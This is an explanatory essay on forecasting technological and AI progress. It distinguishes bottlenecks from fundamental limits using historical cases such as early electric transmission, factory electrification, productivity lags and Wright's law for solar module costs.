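# Temporary bottlenecks and fundamental limits in forecasting AI capability

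## What separates a bottleneck from a limit

A common way to forecast what AI systems will be able to do is to extend a trend, such as the yearly growth in the computing power that developers use to build a new model. Disputes over these forecasts are often about whether a particular obstacle, such as the supply of electricity or the amount of text that people have written, will delay progress or end it.

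Engineers and investors have faced the same question about older technologies, and the answers are now known. Electric power, chipmaking and telecommunications all had apparent limits that proved temporary, but they also fell short of some growth that specialists had confidently projected.

A *bottleneck* is a constraint, such as a shortage of power stations, that more time, money, construction or reorganisation can remove. A *design limit* is a ceiling that holds for one design or method and disappears when the design changes. A *fundamental limit* is a ceiling that physics, mathematics or a finite stock sets for every design. For example, no signal can travel faster than light, and no code can carry more data over a noisy line than Claude Shannon's theorem of 1948 allows. The three are easy to tell apart on paper but can feel identical to an engineer facing one of them, because in each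 case more effort of the usual kind yields very little.

### Edison's one-mile stations

Thomas Edison opened the Pearl Street generating station in lower Manhattan in September 1882. It supplied direct current, which flows in one direction, at 110 volts. The station was enormous for its day and lit one square mile, according to *AC vs. DC*, an article on the engineering-history wiki ETHW. Edison estimated that lighting Manhattan below Central Park would take 36 such stations.

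Edison knew before he built anything that his system would have a short range, and that the reason was price. In a letter to William Pescod of December 10th, 1880, he explained that he planned to supply light for half a mile in every direction, and that this distance "is the limit so far as economy is concerned". Beyond it the copper conductors had to be thicker, and copper was expensive. Where water power made the energy nearly free, he saw no reason not to use conductors four or five miles long.

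By a law of physics, the power a wire wastes as heat is the current squared times the wire's resistance. The power it carries is voltage times current, so a higher voltage can carry the same power with less current and less waste. If a station sends 100 kilowatts at 100 volts through a wire with a resistance of one hundredth of an ohm, the current is 1,000 amperes and the wire wastes 10 kilowatts, a tenth of the total. At 1,000 volts, the current is 100 amperes and the wire wastes 100 watts, a hundredth as much.

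An engineer can also use that gain to send power farther. If the same weight of copper is stretched over twice the distance, the wire is twice as long and has half the cross-section, so its resistance quadruples. Doubling the voltage halves the current, which cuts the square of the current to a quarter and brings the loss back to its original level. Range therefore grows in proportion to voltage. Charles Scott, in *High Voltage Transmission Part IV* (1898), put the commercial ratio at about three miles per thousand volts. At 110 volts that is a third of a mile, not far from Edison's half mile.

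Nobody could change the law of loss, but the 110-volt supply had been chosen to suit the lamps. Frank Sprague refined an English scheme that put two generators in series, with 220 volts between the two outer wires and a neutral wire in the middle so that each lamp still received 110. This expanded the service area from one square mile to three and cut the copper by 62%. The saving follows from the same law, because at double the voltage each wire needs only a quarter of the copper, so three wires weigh three eighths as much as the original two.

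The transformer, a pair of coils on a shared iron core, went much further. An alternating current, which keeps reversing direction, in the first coil induces a current in the second, at a voltage that depends on the ratio of turns. On 20 March 1886 the inventor William Stanley used transformers to light offices and stores in Great Barrington, Massachusetts. ETHW's *Alternating Current Electrification, 1886* describes this as the first practical system of the kind. Stanley raised the voltage to send power along the street and, as National MagLab's *Stanley Transformer 1886* recounts, lowered it again in his customers' basements. This was a *bypass*, which uses another design, material or input to get the wanted result without passing the limit. Wires still lost power in the same way, but the voltage on the line no longer had to match the voltage of the lamps.

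Low voltage, not direct current, limited Pearl Street's design. The two were easy to confuse while alternating current offered the only easy way to raise the voltage. Hitachi Energy's *The world's most powerful transmission system* (2020) describes a direct-current line in China that carries 12,000 megawatts over 3,293 kilometres at 1.1 million volts, ten thousand times the voltage of Pearl Street.

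### Which constraint binds, and for how long

At any moment, one constraint, called the *binding constraint*, usually limits progress, and relaxing any other changes little. Bigger generators at Pearl Street would not have helped a customer three miles away. The binding constraint also changes over time. Edison needed a lamp filament that lasted before distance mattered, and after Stanley solved the distance problem, alternating current still lacked a reliable motor.

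Thomas Hughes, a historian of technology, called the lagging part a *reverse salient* in *Networks of Power* (1983), a study of how electric systems grew. The term is military and refers to a stretch of front line that has fallen behind the rest. *How Did The Heroic Inventors Do It?*, his article in Invention & Technology, defines reverse salients as "missing or inadequate components that restrict the development of the whole". One example in *Networks of Power* is the high cost of sending direct current over a distance, as Spinuzzi (2004) notes in a review. Hughes told an interviewer in American Heritage's *We Get the Technology We Deserve* that he found "bottleneck" too rigid and too simple for something so irregular.

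Inventors search for reverse salients, the lagging parts of a system, because a single improvement there lets the whole system advance. By the mid-1880s everyone in the field knew that alternating current needed a motor, and five inventors in three countries patented motors and generators for it almost simultaneously. For a forecaster, then, the slow progress of a conspicuously lagging part is a poor guide to its future, since much of the profession may be working on it. But this attention doesn't guarantee success. Edison spent most of the 1890s improving a plant for separating iron ore, and the venture failed despite his improvements because cheaper ore from Lake Superior brought the price down.

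Even a constraint that is certain to be removed takes time to remove. *Lead time* is the time from the decision to add capacity until that capacity works. In October 1878 Edison told the New York *Sun* that he had solved the main problems of electric lighting and would soon light downtown New York with 500,000 bulbs. He had not yet solved them, and four years later his system supplied 12,843 bulbs, according to *Invention & Technology*. The forecast was too high by a factor of nearly forty, not because of any fundamental limit, but because much inventing and building still had to be done.

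The main question about a fundamental limit is how far away it is. *Headroom* is the ratio between a calculated limit and the best current practice. *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (Markov, 2014) surveyed the known limits on computing and found that headroom varies enormously. The voltage that powers a chip cannot go much below about 200 millivolts, and chips at the time used about five times that, so the headroom was about five. Other limits were too distant to be useful for planning. Two calculations from basic physics implied that Moore's law, the periodic doubling of the number of transistors that fit on a chip, could continue for another 150 and 600 years. The chip industry's consensus was 10 to 20 years, because of technology and cost. Markov concludes that reasonably tight limits are rare. Large headroom shows that the fundamental limit is not what constrains progress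 today, but something else may still constrain it soon.

### Two opposite errors

A forecaster who mistakes a bottleneck or a design limit for a fundamental limit will predict too little progress. Scott made this error in the same 1898 paper, even though he worked for Westinghouse and had the best measurements in the world.

The company had strung wires over a little more than two miles of mountain near Telluride, Colorado, and raised the voltage in steps. At 50,000 volts the wires glowed at night and hissed so loudly that they could be heard several hundred feet away. Energy was leaking through the air from one wire to the other. The leak was small below 45,000 volts and then climbed steeply, reaching 16.4 kilowatts at 59,000. Scott concluded that this loss "seems to determine a positive limit" at around 50,000 or 60,000 volts, and thought a material increase was unlikely. Under his three-mile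 rule, that limit capped economical transmission at 150 to 180 miles. The Chinese line runs at eighteen times the highest voltage in his range and is more than 2,000 miles long.

Scott already had evidence against the ceiling. His full paper, *High Voltage Power Transmission* (1898), reports that the loss fell when the wires were thicker or further apart. In a 1906 handbook (available from Project Gutenberg), the engineer Alton Adams reworked the Telluride figures. At 47,300 volts, wires 15 inches apart leaked about 1,215 watts per mile, and wires 52 inches apart leaked 122. Adams calculated that a 200-mile line with the wider spacing would lose over 1.2 megawatts at 80,000 volts, and he called such leakage an "absolute, physical limit". He then explained that engineers could avoid it by giving each wire its own row of poles, as far from the others as necessary.

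Scott listed wire thickness and spacing among the things that affect the loss, and he hedged his conclusion. His mistake, which other forecasters could easily repeat, was to assume that "favorable commercial conditions" would stay roughly like the poles and cross-arms of the 1890s. Builders can't change how air breaks down under high voltage, but they can choose how far apart to put the wires.

The opposite error, treating a real limit as a temporary bottleneck, produces forecasts that are too high. Around the turn of this century, the semiconductor industry's consensus roadmap predicted that processors would run at 10 gigahertz, or ten billion cycles a second, but that generation of chips ran at 3 to 4. Markov attributes the error to "assuming technological solutions long before they were developed and validated" and to overlooking important limits. The assumption was understandable, because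 chipmakers had already overcome a long series of obstacles, including an optical formula that seemed to rule out printing features as small as those they later printed.

The two errors make it hard to draw a general lesson from history. Someone who generalizes from Scott's mistake will expect a way around every limit, while someone who generalizes from the 10-gigahertz processor will distrust every trend. It helps to follow Markov's more modest advice and work out which assumptions a limit depends on when progress runs into it, which in Scott's case meant the spacing of the wires.

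### Inputs, capability and use

Constraints on AI raise a further difficulty because people forecast at least three different things under the same name. Telling them apart requires a few terms. *Training* produces a model by adjusting billions of internal numbers until the model predicts its training data well. *Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Developers count text in *tokens*, units of about three quarters of an English word. *Inference* is running the finished model, for instance to answer a question, and each run uses computing power.

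AI forecasts may concern inputs (chips, electricity, data and the money to buy them), capability (what models can do) or use (how many people and firms use the models, and for what). *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, was commissioned by Google DeepMind. It covers all three and shows how differently they behave. Inputs are the most regular. Training compute for the largest models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and Epoch expected the leading models of 2030 to use about a thousand times as much as those of 2025.

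Forecasting capability from inputs requires an extra premise. Epoch assumes that computing power is the binding constraint. Advanced AI may well need new ideas too, but on this view researchers will probably find them faster than companies can build hardware. If so, a forecast of compute provides most of what is needed to forecast capability. Epoch acknowledges that researchers disagree about this premise. If ideas are the binding constraint, models could stall even while chip production grows as expected, and a good enough idea could make models improve faster than the hardware trend suggests. The premise is also weakest for skills that models do not yet have. Once a model shows some progress on a task, more compute predictably brings further progress, but while the model is still guessing at random, forecasters have no trend to extend.

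Putting AI to use has its own constraints, which more chips don't relax. In Epoch AI's example, drug trials and approvals take so long that the drugs reaching patients by 2030 were already in development in 2025, however good AI becomes at proposing molecules. Alternating current was also adopted slowly. Stanley's transformers worked in 1886, but cities had invested hundreds of millions of dollars in direct-current equipment, and New York Edison did not begin converting its network until 1928. According to ETHW, the last direct-current customer in Manhattan stayed connected until 2007.

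## Electric motors, computers and AI: why productivity gains come late

American factories bought electric motors long before the motors made them much more productive. Frank Sprague introduced the first reliable motors of more than one horsepower in 1885, but manufacturing productivity did not surge until after 1919. A delay like this, between a technology's arrival and its effect on measured productivity, is called a *productivity lag*. It makes forecasting harder because a technology that will eventually raise productivity can look the same, for decades, as one that never will.

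### From one shaft to a motor on every machine

Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, reconstructed the change from what engineers and factory owners wrote at the time. In a steam-powered factory, a single engine turned the line shafts, metal rods about three inches thick that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion to shorter countershafts and from there down to the machines, so the machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts turned from morning to night, however few machines were in use. If the engine or a line shaft broke, a whole room or even the factory stopped. Turning the shafting alone took between a third and three quarters of the engine's power.

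At first, electric motors replaced only the steam engine. A professor who visited a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895 found the motors in the basement, near the steam engines they had replaced, with belts running to the mill's shafts. One motor drove 1,200 looms. The power now came by wire from a dam upriver, but a weaver upstairs would have noticed little difference.

During the 1890s some factories cut their shafting into short lengths and gave each group of machines its own motor. General Electric's works at Schenectady, New York, used 43 motors to turn almost exactly a mile of shafting. With this *group drive*, a foreman could shut down one department while the others kept running. Factories that adopted it typically burned 20 to 25% less coal. But fuel made up only about 0.5 to 3% of the cost of a finished product, so even a 25% saving on coal cut the total cost by less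 than 1%.

The larger gain came from *unit drive*, which put a motor on each machine. It looked wasteful because it often needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as driving machines in groups. The machines in a group rarely all work at full load together, so a shared motor only has to meet their average demand plus a margin, while separate motors must each meet their own machine's peak. Most engineers of the 1890s advised against unit drive for all but the largest machines.

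In return, owners could put machines wherever they liked, such as in the order the work passed through them, and rearrange them later. With the belts gone, overhead cranes could reach every part of the floor. The US Government Printing Office fitted 40 more presses into the same floor area. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, reported that manufacturers had told him output often rose by 20 or 30%, or more, with the same floor space, machinery and workers. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed electric drive even if it had used several times as much power as the shafts.

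Anyone who had forecast the value of electrification from coal bills would have done the sum correctly and still missed most of the benefit.

### Why factories waited

Unit drive existed before 1900 but did not become the usual method until after the First World War, partly because machine builders had to adapt their designs. In 1901 most machine tools were not built to connect directly to a motor. In 1904 the engineer F. B. Duncan complained that there would be no permanent advance until "the motor and the tool are designed for each other". By that year several of the largest lathe makers had adapted 30% of their range.

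Electricity was also hard to buy. In 1909 factories generated the current for 64% of their motor capacity, so an owner who wanted motors often needed a generating plant too. By 1919 utilities powered 57% of motor capacity. They had built large steam turbines and connected their networks, and their prices fell substantially in real terms from about 1914 to 1917, according to David and Wright's *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (2003).

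David and Wright attribute most of the delay before the 1920s to the fact that the old factories still worked. Suppose an old steam mill spends 9 cents on wages, materials and fuel for each yard of cloth. A new electric mill would spend 8 cents, plus 2 cents to pay for the building and machines. The owner of the steam mill has already paid for the building, so switching would raise the cost of a yard from 9 cents to 10. Anyone building a new mill would choose the electric design, because a new steam mill would cost 11 cents a yard. In a case like this, the better technology spreads only as fast as the industry expands or its buildings wear out. One shoe factory in Maine ran on electrically driven line shafts until 1962.

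Many owners added motors to old factories, but it was harder to gain from a new layout in a building designed around shafts. Unit drive suited single-storey factories with the machines in a line, and with light walls and roofs that did not have to carry heavy shafting. Firms had a chance to build such factories in the 1920s, when money for investment was plentiful.

In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David made this history famous as a precedent for computers. Motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical drive in American factories in 1899, and they passed the halfway mark only around 1920, about forty years after the first central power stations. Devine's figures show how little productivity moved in the meantime:

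| Year | Electric motors' share of factory drive capacity | Output per hour worked (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 146.2 | 69.9 |
| 1909 | about 25% | 166.5 | 59.4 |
| 1919 | 53% | 186.6 | 48.9 |
| 1929 | 78% | 321.5 | 74.5 |

The motors' share more than doubled between 1909 and 1919, while output per hour rose by only 12% and output per unit of capital fell. In the next decade the share rose by slightly less, yet output per hour rose by 72%. The spread of motors alone therefore cannot explain the timing. Devine and David both argue that factories changed how they used their motors. This is plausible, but nobody collected comprehensive figures on which drive systems factories used, so Devine had to infer the spread of unit drive from engineers' debates, the design of machine tools and the growth of the utilities.

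### The surge of the 1920s

Economists usually measure the surge by *total factor productivity* (TFP), the part of output growth that measured growth in labour and capital does not explain. To calculate it, they weight the growth of each input by its share of income and subtract the result from the growth of output:

TFP growth = output growth − (capital's share × capital growth) − (labour's share × labour growth)

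If output grows by 5%, capital by 4% and labour by 1%, and capital receives 30% of income, then the inputs account for 1.2 + 0.7 = 1.9 points of growth. The remaining 3.1 points are growth in total factor productivity (TFP), which includes the effects of better machines and layouts, but also better management, errors in the data and anything else the statisticians left out.

In American manufacturing, total factor productivity (TFP) grew by 0.2% a year between 1909 and 1919 and by 5.3% a year between 1919 and 1929. David and Wright found that growth accelerated in 13 of 14 industry groups. The exception was transport equipment, where TFP had already grown exceptionally fast in the previous decade. They take this breadth as a sign of a common cause, since a few lucky inventions would have raised productivity in only a few industries.

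*Early twentieth century productivity growth dynamics* (1999) tested whether electricity caused the acceleration in manufacturing productivity growth, and found that growth accelerated more in industries that took up more electric drive. Crafts (2001), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, reports that this relationship implies that electric drive contributed 2.4 percentage points a year to manufacturing TFP growth in the 1920s, a little under half of the 5.1-point acceleration.

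Comparing industries rules out a general boom as the reason some gained more than others. The comparison is much weaker evidence that motors caused the gain, because an industry with rising sales would have built new factories, and a new factory of the 1920s came with newer machines and often newer managers as well as motors. Turning differences between industries into a national total also requires assuming that an industry with no extra electric drive would have gained nothing from electricity.

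Manufacturing was also changing in other ways at the time. Henry Ford had openly promoted his assembly-line methods, and other firms were copying them. Devine mentions in *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing* that Ford's company cut the time from ore in the mine to finished car from 14 days to 3.4, largely by controlling the flow of materials between its mines, ships, railways and plants. War and then legislation had ended mass immigration from Europe, and industrial wages after 1920 were 50 to 70% higher, relative to prices, than ten years before, which gave employers a strong reason to save labour. David and Wright say that a narrowly technological explanation is inadequate, and they describe the surge as the result of electrification combining with a new labour market. Even complete knowledge of motors would not have let a forecaster in 1900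 predict when the surge would come.

The size of the productivity gains was no easier to foresee. Britain built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, and by the end of the 1930s its factories had electrified about as far as American ones. Manufacturing TFP growth rose there too, but only from 0.6% a year before 1914 to 1.9% between 1924 and 1937. In Japan it rose from 2.2% to 4.3% in the 1920s and then fell back to 2.2%. Japanese factories relied entirely on borrowed technology, and by 1930 they had electrified further than American ones. Countries that adopt a technology later can avoid the leader's mistakes, so the American lag may be closer to the long end of what to expect.

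### What happened inside factories

Industry totals mix factories that changed with factories that did not. Damron (2025), in *Gains from factory electrification*, used reports on individual factories published by North Carolina's labour department, including reports on 714 cotton mills between 1905 and 1926. The share of mills using electricity rose from 5% to 83% over those years.

Damron compared each mill with itself before and after it electrified, and with mills that had not electrified over the same period. Electrification raised output per worker by 10% and TFP by 9%. Because the two figures are so close, extra machinery and power can explain little of the gain, and Damron credits the rearrangement of the factory. The mills did not run more night shifts or move to more valuable products, so neither explains the gain. Mills that used only electricity were more productive than mills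 that combined it with steam or water. This fits the argument that old equipment got in the way, although this comparison does not rule out that better-run mills electrified more completely.

A gain of about 10% is well below the 20 to 30% that Crocker's manufacturers reported. Owners who had succeeded were more likely to report their results, so the lower figure is probably closer to the average for cotton mills.

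The gain is also small compared with the surge of the 1920s. TFP growth of 5.3% a year compounds to nearly 70% over a decade. If every factory that switched to electricity gained 9%, and the electric share rose by 25 percentage points, the direct effect would be a little over 2%. Some of the difference may come from factories that already had motors and moved from group to unit drive, a change that Damron's records do not show. Other industries may also have gained more than cotton did. Even so, much of the surge could have come from Ford's methods, higher wages and better management.

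Damron's evidence on which factories delayed electrification supports the old explanations and adds to them. Mills whose owners had already invested in water power were less likely to electrify than steam-powered ones. In other industries, corporations electrified much more often than partnerships and individual owners, mainly because they had more capital. Factories within 30 kilometres of a hydroelectric plant also electrified much more often than those more than 70 kilometres away.

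Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues (2020) give this last point much more weight in *Powering Up Productivity*. They studied American manufacturing from 1890 to 1940 and reasoned that cheap electricity should matter most to industries that used a lot of power. If so, the productivity gap between those industries and the rest should have widened more in counties near a hydroelectric plant than in counties far from one.

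Electricity raised productivity quickly in factories near power plants. Within 70 kilometres of a plant, an industry at the 75th percentile of energy use had gained about 4% in output per worker by 1900, relative to one at the 25th percentile, and about 11% by 1920. There was no such difference in 1880, before the plants existed. When Fiszbein and colleagues compared industries across the whole country, regardless of location, the gains appeared only in 1930, as in David's account. They conclude that the main obstacle was expensive or unavailable power, and that factories could reorganise quickly once they had it. Within about ten years, firms near the plants were already using more capital per worker and a wider range of occupations.

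This seriously challenges the idea that people need decades to learn how to use a new technology, but does not refute it. The gains are in output per worker, so some of them reflect additional capital, which would not count as TFP. Full local figures on electricity use by industry exist only for 1920, so the early result relies on distance from a power plant rather than on observed motors. The study does show convincingly that a national lag can hide places where the technology raised output per worker almost at once.

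Later estimates have also reduced the share of growth attributed to electricity. Crafts, Gerben Bakker and Pieter Woltjer recalculated American TFP for 1899 to 1941 with better data on more sectors. In their abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *New results on total factor productivity and the import of creative destruction* (2017), they reject the view that electricity and three other great inventions caused most of the growth, either directly or through spillovers. Their conclusion concerns the whole economy; within manufacturing in the 1920s, according to Damron, estimates of this kind still attribute between a quarter and a half of TFP growth to electrification.

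### Computers and Solow's remark

In 1987 Robert Solow, who had pioneered the measurement of TFP thirty years earlier, wrote: "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". Growth in American output per hour did slow, from 3.4% a year between 1948 and 1973 to 1.2% between 1979 and 1997, according to *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth* in Issues in Science and Technology. David replied that an observer in 1900 could have said the same about dynamos, and that computers would raise productivity once firms had reorganised around them.

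Crafts disputed the premise that the gains from computers came late. He added up each technology's contribution to growth from the equipment firms installed, productivity gains among the firms that made it, and spillovers to users where estimates existed. Information and communications technology contributed about 0.7 percentage points a year to American growth from 1974 to the mid-1990s. Electricity contributed roughly half as much before 1919. In the 1920s it contributed about one point a year, of which about 0.7 points came from the spillovers from better factories. Those spillovers added 2.4 points to growth in manufacturing, which was about 30% of the economy.

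Steam took even longer to raise productivity. James Watt improved the steam engine in 1769, yet by one estimate that Crafts cites, British national income in 1800 would have been only about 0.1% lower without the invention. Water power long remained cheaper for most users, and steam contributed appreciably to growth only with the railways, after 1830. Computers contributed sooner than steam had, and Crafts thought the puzzle was why economists had expected more from them so soon. Total growth was poor in those years because other sources of growth had weakened.

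The comparison is somewhat biased in favor of computers, as Crafts acknowledges. Statisticians adjust computer prices for improvements in quality, which raises the measured amount of equipment, but no such adjustment exists for steam engines or generators.

American productivity growth revived around 1995. The contribution of information technology more than doubled, and TFP growth outside the computer-making industries rose from 0.51 to 1.13 points a year. Robert Gordon, a leading sceptic, argued that much of the improvement among firms using computers was cyclical. In a boom, firms get more out of their existing staff and equipment, so output per hour rises temporarily whatever the technology. Gordon also thought that computers and the internet mattered less than electricity and the other great inventions of the late nineteenth century.

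In 2001 Crafts thought it was too early to decide, but he cited two pieces of evidence against a purely cyclical explanation. The gains were concentrated in industries that used information technology heavily, and studies of individual firms had found that reorganising around computers raised productivity after a delay. The revival then outlasted the 2001 recession, which a boom alone would not explain. But productivity growth slowed again from about 2005. Ten good years were less than the analogy had led people to expect, so Gordon's broader doubt has held up better than the cyclical argument.

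David and Wright defended the analogy in 2003 by arguing that it had never been a prediction of when gains would arrive. In their view, a general-purpose technology raises productivity when particular conditions coincide, such as cheap power and expensive labour in the 1920s, so there is no reason to expect the same gains in another country or century. They regarded the slowdown as part of a long transition and saw signs that a faster phase was coming. This is a reasonable account of the history, but it is hard to use in forecasting because no delay in productivity gains could count as evidence against a theory that allows a lag of any length.

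### The arithmetic of the J-curve

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson made the argument more precise in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). A firm that adopts a new technology also has to retrain people, redesign procedures and clean up its data. This work creates a lasting asset, but accountants and national statisticians mostly record only its cost. Faster, Please!'s *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* also argues, less formally, that learning and investment can make an innovation seem to hurt productivity at first.

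Suppose a firm uses inputs worth 100 each year and sells goods worth 100. In years 2 and 3 it moves a tenth of its people and equipment from production to reorganisation. The new system, which cost 20 in all, starts working in year 4 and earns a return of 15%, or 3 a year.

| Year | Recorded inputs | Goods sold | Unrecorded investment | Measured productivity | Productivity with the asset counted |
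|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 100 | 90 | 10 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 100 | 90 | 10 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 100 | 103 | 0 | 1.03 | 1.00 |

In years 2 and 3 the firm produces goods worth 90 and reorganisation worth 10, so its true output is still 100. In year 4 it makes goods worth 103, using recorded inputs of 100 and unrecorded services worth 3 from the new system. Its efficiency never changes, but its measured productivity falls by 10% and then rises by 14%, in a J shape.

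If the reorganisation makes the firm more efficient and it sells goods worth 110 in year 4, measured productivity is 1.10, but the correct figure is 110 divided by 103, or about 1.07. The statistics understate the technology's effect at first and overstate it later.

Unrecorded spending reduces measured growth only while that spending is rising. Between years 2 and 3 the firm's spending on reorganisation stays the same, and measured growth is correctly zero. The J-curve can therefore explain a decades-long slowdown only if unrecorded spending grows faster than the rest of output for most of that time.

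Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated the hidden investment from share prices, reasoning that investors pay more for a firm than its recorded assets are worth if it also owns valuable unrecorded ones. When they counted the unrecorded assets that accompany computer hardware and software, their estimate of the level of American TFP at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official figure. This method can overstate hidden assets, because share prices also rise when firms gain monopoly power or investors are too optimistic.

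The reorganisation in the example could also fail, with the firm going back to selling 100 in year 4. Its measured productivity in the first three years would still be 1.00, 0.90 and 0.90, so a dip by itself is no evidence that a gain will follow.

### AI in firms

Kristina McElheran and colleagues looked for this curve in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025), using Census Bureau surveys of manufacturers for 2017 and 2021. They studied AI used in production, before chatbots became widespread. Firms that adopted it became less productive and less profitable in the short run. These firms also accumulated more half-finished goods, bought more robots and cut staff, which suggests that the disruption was in the production process.

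The losses fell mainly on older businesses, and about a third of the loss among older plants came from dropping established routines for managing production. Firms that had adopted AI before 2017 and survived grew faster later on. But if the firms that AI hurt most had closed by 2021, the survivors' growth would look like the rising part of a J-curve even if the average adopter had lost money.

*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, provides some of the best evidence on how chatbots affect workers. They surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations in late 2023 and 2024 and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Most employers were encouraging chatbot use. Users reported saving an average of about 3% of their working time, but the records showed no effect on earnings or hours, and the estimates ruled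 out average effects larger than 1%.

Pay and hours are indirect measures of productivity, since an employer might get more work from the same people for the same wage. But a 3% saving would be hard to find even in national productivity figures. If workers in jobs that made up a third of the economy turned all of it into output, the total gain would be 1%. If adoption took several years, the gain in any one year would be a fraction of that, which is smaller than ordinary swings in the business cycle. And if productivity accelerated during an AI investment boom, national totals could not separate the effects of using AI from those of a busy economy, which is the problem Gordon raised about the late 1990s.

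Both studies describe systems much weaker than current ones. They provide evidence about how firms absorb a new tool, but little about what AI could do for a firm that had reorganised around it.

### Lag or failure

A productivity lag is evidence about adoption. The lag for electricity reflected expensive power, machine tools built for belts, scarce capital and existing factories that were still too useful to replace. Time and investment removed these bottlenecks. None of them was a fundamental limit on what motors could do, although some early motors did have technical faults, such as a speed that was hard to vary. A forecaster who had read the flat productivity figures of 1909 to 1919 as a limit on electric power would have dismissed it just before the decade of its largest productivity gains.

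Likewise, AI's small effects in Danish pay records are compatible with rapid progress in what models can do, so they should hardly change a forecast of capability. They should change a forecast of economic growth, because growth depends on how much the models are used. Rising capability also does not guarantee a payoff, as Edison found with his ore-separating plant.

Forecasters can tell a lag from a failure by looking at firms that don't face the supposed obstacles. If expensive power was holding factories back, then those near waterfalls, a source of cheap power, should have gained early, and Fiszbein and colleagues found that they did. For AI, the equivalent firms would be young ones with no old procedures to dismantle, or those that have redesigned a whole process instead of giving chatbots to existing staff. If these firms still show no gain after several years, the need to reorganise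 is a weak explanation for the lack of gains at other firms. The comparison has to include firms that abandoned AI or failed after adopting it, because a study of only the survivors will show a J-curve even if adopters as a whole don't follow one.

It also helps to check whether the obstacle is shrinking, because one that stays the same size gives no reason to expect a late payoff. By 1919, years before productivity rose, a forecaster could have seen that utilities supplied more of factories' electricity than the factories' own generators did, and that toolmakers were designing machines for electric motors.

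Anyone who attributes a disappointing result to a lag should say how long the lag will last and how large the gain will be. Crafts's comparison gives a rough guide to the length, with lags of more than sixty years for steam, about forty for electricity, and less for computers. Three cases are too few to establish a trend, but they make it hard to defend a forecast in which AI takes longer to raise productivity than the electric motor did.

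## Solar modules and coal plants: what Wright's law can and cannot foresee

Factories near cheap power were the first to benefit from electric motors, so a forecaster in 1900 would have wanted to know how fast the price of electricity would fall. The costs of many products fall regularly enough for the past trend to be a useful guide. Coal-fired electricity followed such a trend for about seventy years before departing from it, while solar panels have stayed close to theirs for more than forty years.

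### Cost, production and time

In 1936 Theodore Wright, who later ran American aircraft production during the Second World War, proposed that the cost of building an aeroplane falls as a power of the number already built. Economists now apply *Wright's law* to all kinds of products:

unit cost = a × (cumulative production)^(−b)

Here a is the cost of the first unit, and b sets how steeply the cost falls. The *learning rate* is the percentage by which the cost falls each time cumulative production doubles, and it equals 1 − 2^(−b). If b is 0.32, the learning rate is about 20%. Cost estimators still rely on this formula, and *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) uses it to project the cost of magnets and lasers for fusion plants.

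Suppose the first unit costs $1,000 and the learning rate is 20%. The second unit then costs $800, the fourth $640, and the 1,024th, after ten doublings, $107. The first doubling took one extra unit and the tenth took 512. If a factory has been running for a year and its output stays constant, its next doublings take one year, then two, then four, then eight. Its unit costs therefore fall more and more slowly, even though the learning rate never changes.

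The main rival to Wright's law is a generalised form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage every year, however much anyone produces. If Wright's law describes cause and effect, a government can bring the next price cut forward by buying extra solar panels. Under Moore's law, the purchase would not change when the price falls.

In most data, however, Wright's law and Moore's law are almost impossible to tell apart. If cumulative production grows at a steady rate r, then after t years it equals its starting value times e^(rt). Putting that into Wright's law gives a cost proportional to e^(−brt), which falls at the steady rate b × r, as under Moore's law. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) estimated b at 0.38 for solar modules, a learning rate of 23%, and r at 0.318. The product of the two is 0.121, the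 same rate of decline they found by fitting module cost directly against time.

Swings in production don't help much either, because cumulative production smooths them out. For a product whose output grows by about 10% a year, growth in cumulative production swings only a little over a fifth as much as growth in output.

### Scoring forecasts from the past

A *hindcast* is a forecast made with only the data available at a past date, then scored against what followed. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, ran hindcasts for 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, with between 10 and 39 years of data each. For each starting year, they fitted six formulas to the earlier costs and compared the forecasts with the later costs. Three of the formulas were Wright's law, Moore's law, and Wright's law with a one-year lag. A fourth, proposed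 by Goddard, used annual rather than cumulative production, on the theory that costs fall because of economies of scale. The last two each combined a pair of these ideas.

Wright's law gave the most accurate forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. Goddard's formula did worse over short periods, which suggests that past production carries some information that current output does not. The formula that combined Wright's and Moore's laws fitted past data well, but its extra parameter let it fit noise, and its forecasts were so erratic that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the final comparison. Forecast errors differed about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas.

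Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how wrong such forecasts should be. They treated the logarithm of cost as a *random walk with drift*:

log cost this year = log cost last year + average yearly change + random shock

A shock in this model is permanent. If a shortage raises the price by 10% this year, next year's decline starts from the higher price. For a forecast h years ahead, based on m past yearly changes, the typical error is

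K × √(h + h²/m)

where K is the typical size of a yearly shock. The h inside the square root comes from future shocks piling up. The h²/m comes from misjudging the trend itself, a mistake that grows with every year of extrapolation and shrinks with more history.

Farmer and Lafond had 33 yearly changes for solar modules, with a K of 0.15. For these values, the formula gives a typical error of about 15% after one year, a factor of 1.7 after ten and a factor of 2.3 after twenty. With only five yearly changes, the twenty-year error would be a factor of 4.5. Real errors are larger than the formula predicts, because a shock in one year tends to continue into the next. Once Farmer and Lafond allowed for this, the predicted errors matched those of more than 6,000 hindcasts for 53 technologies, up to 20 years ahead.

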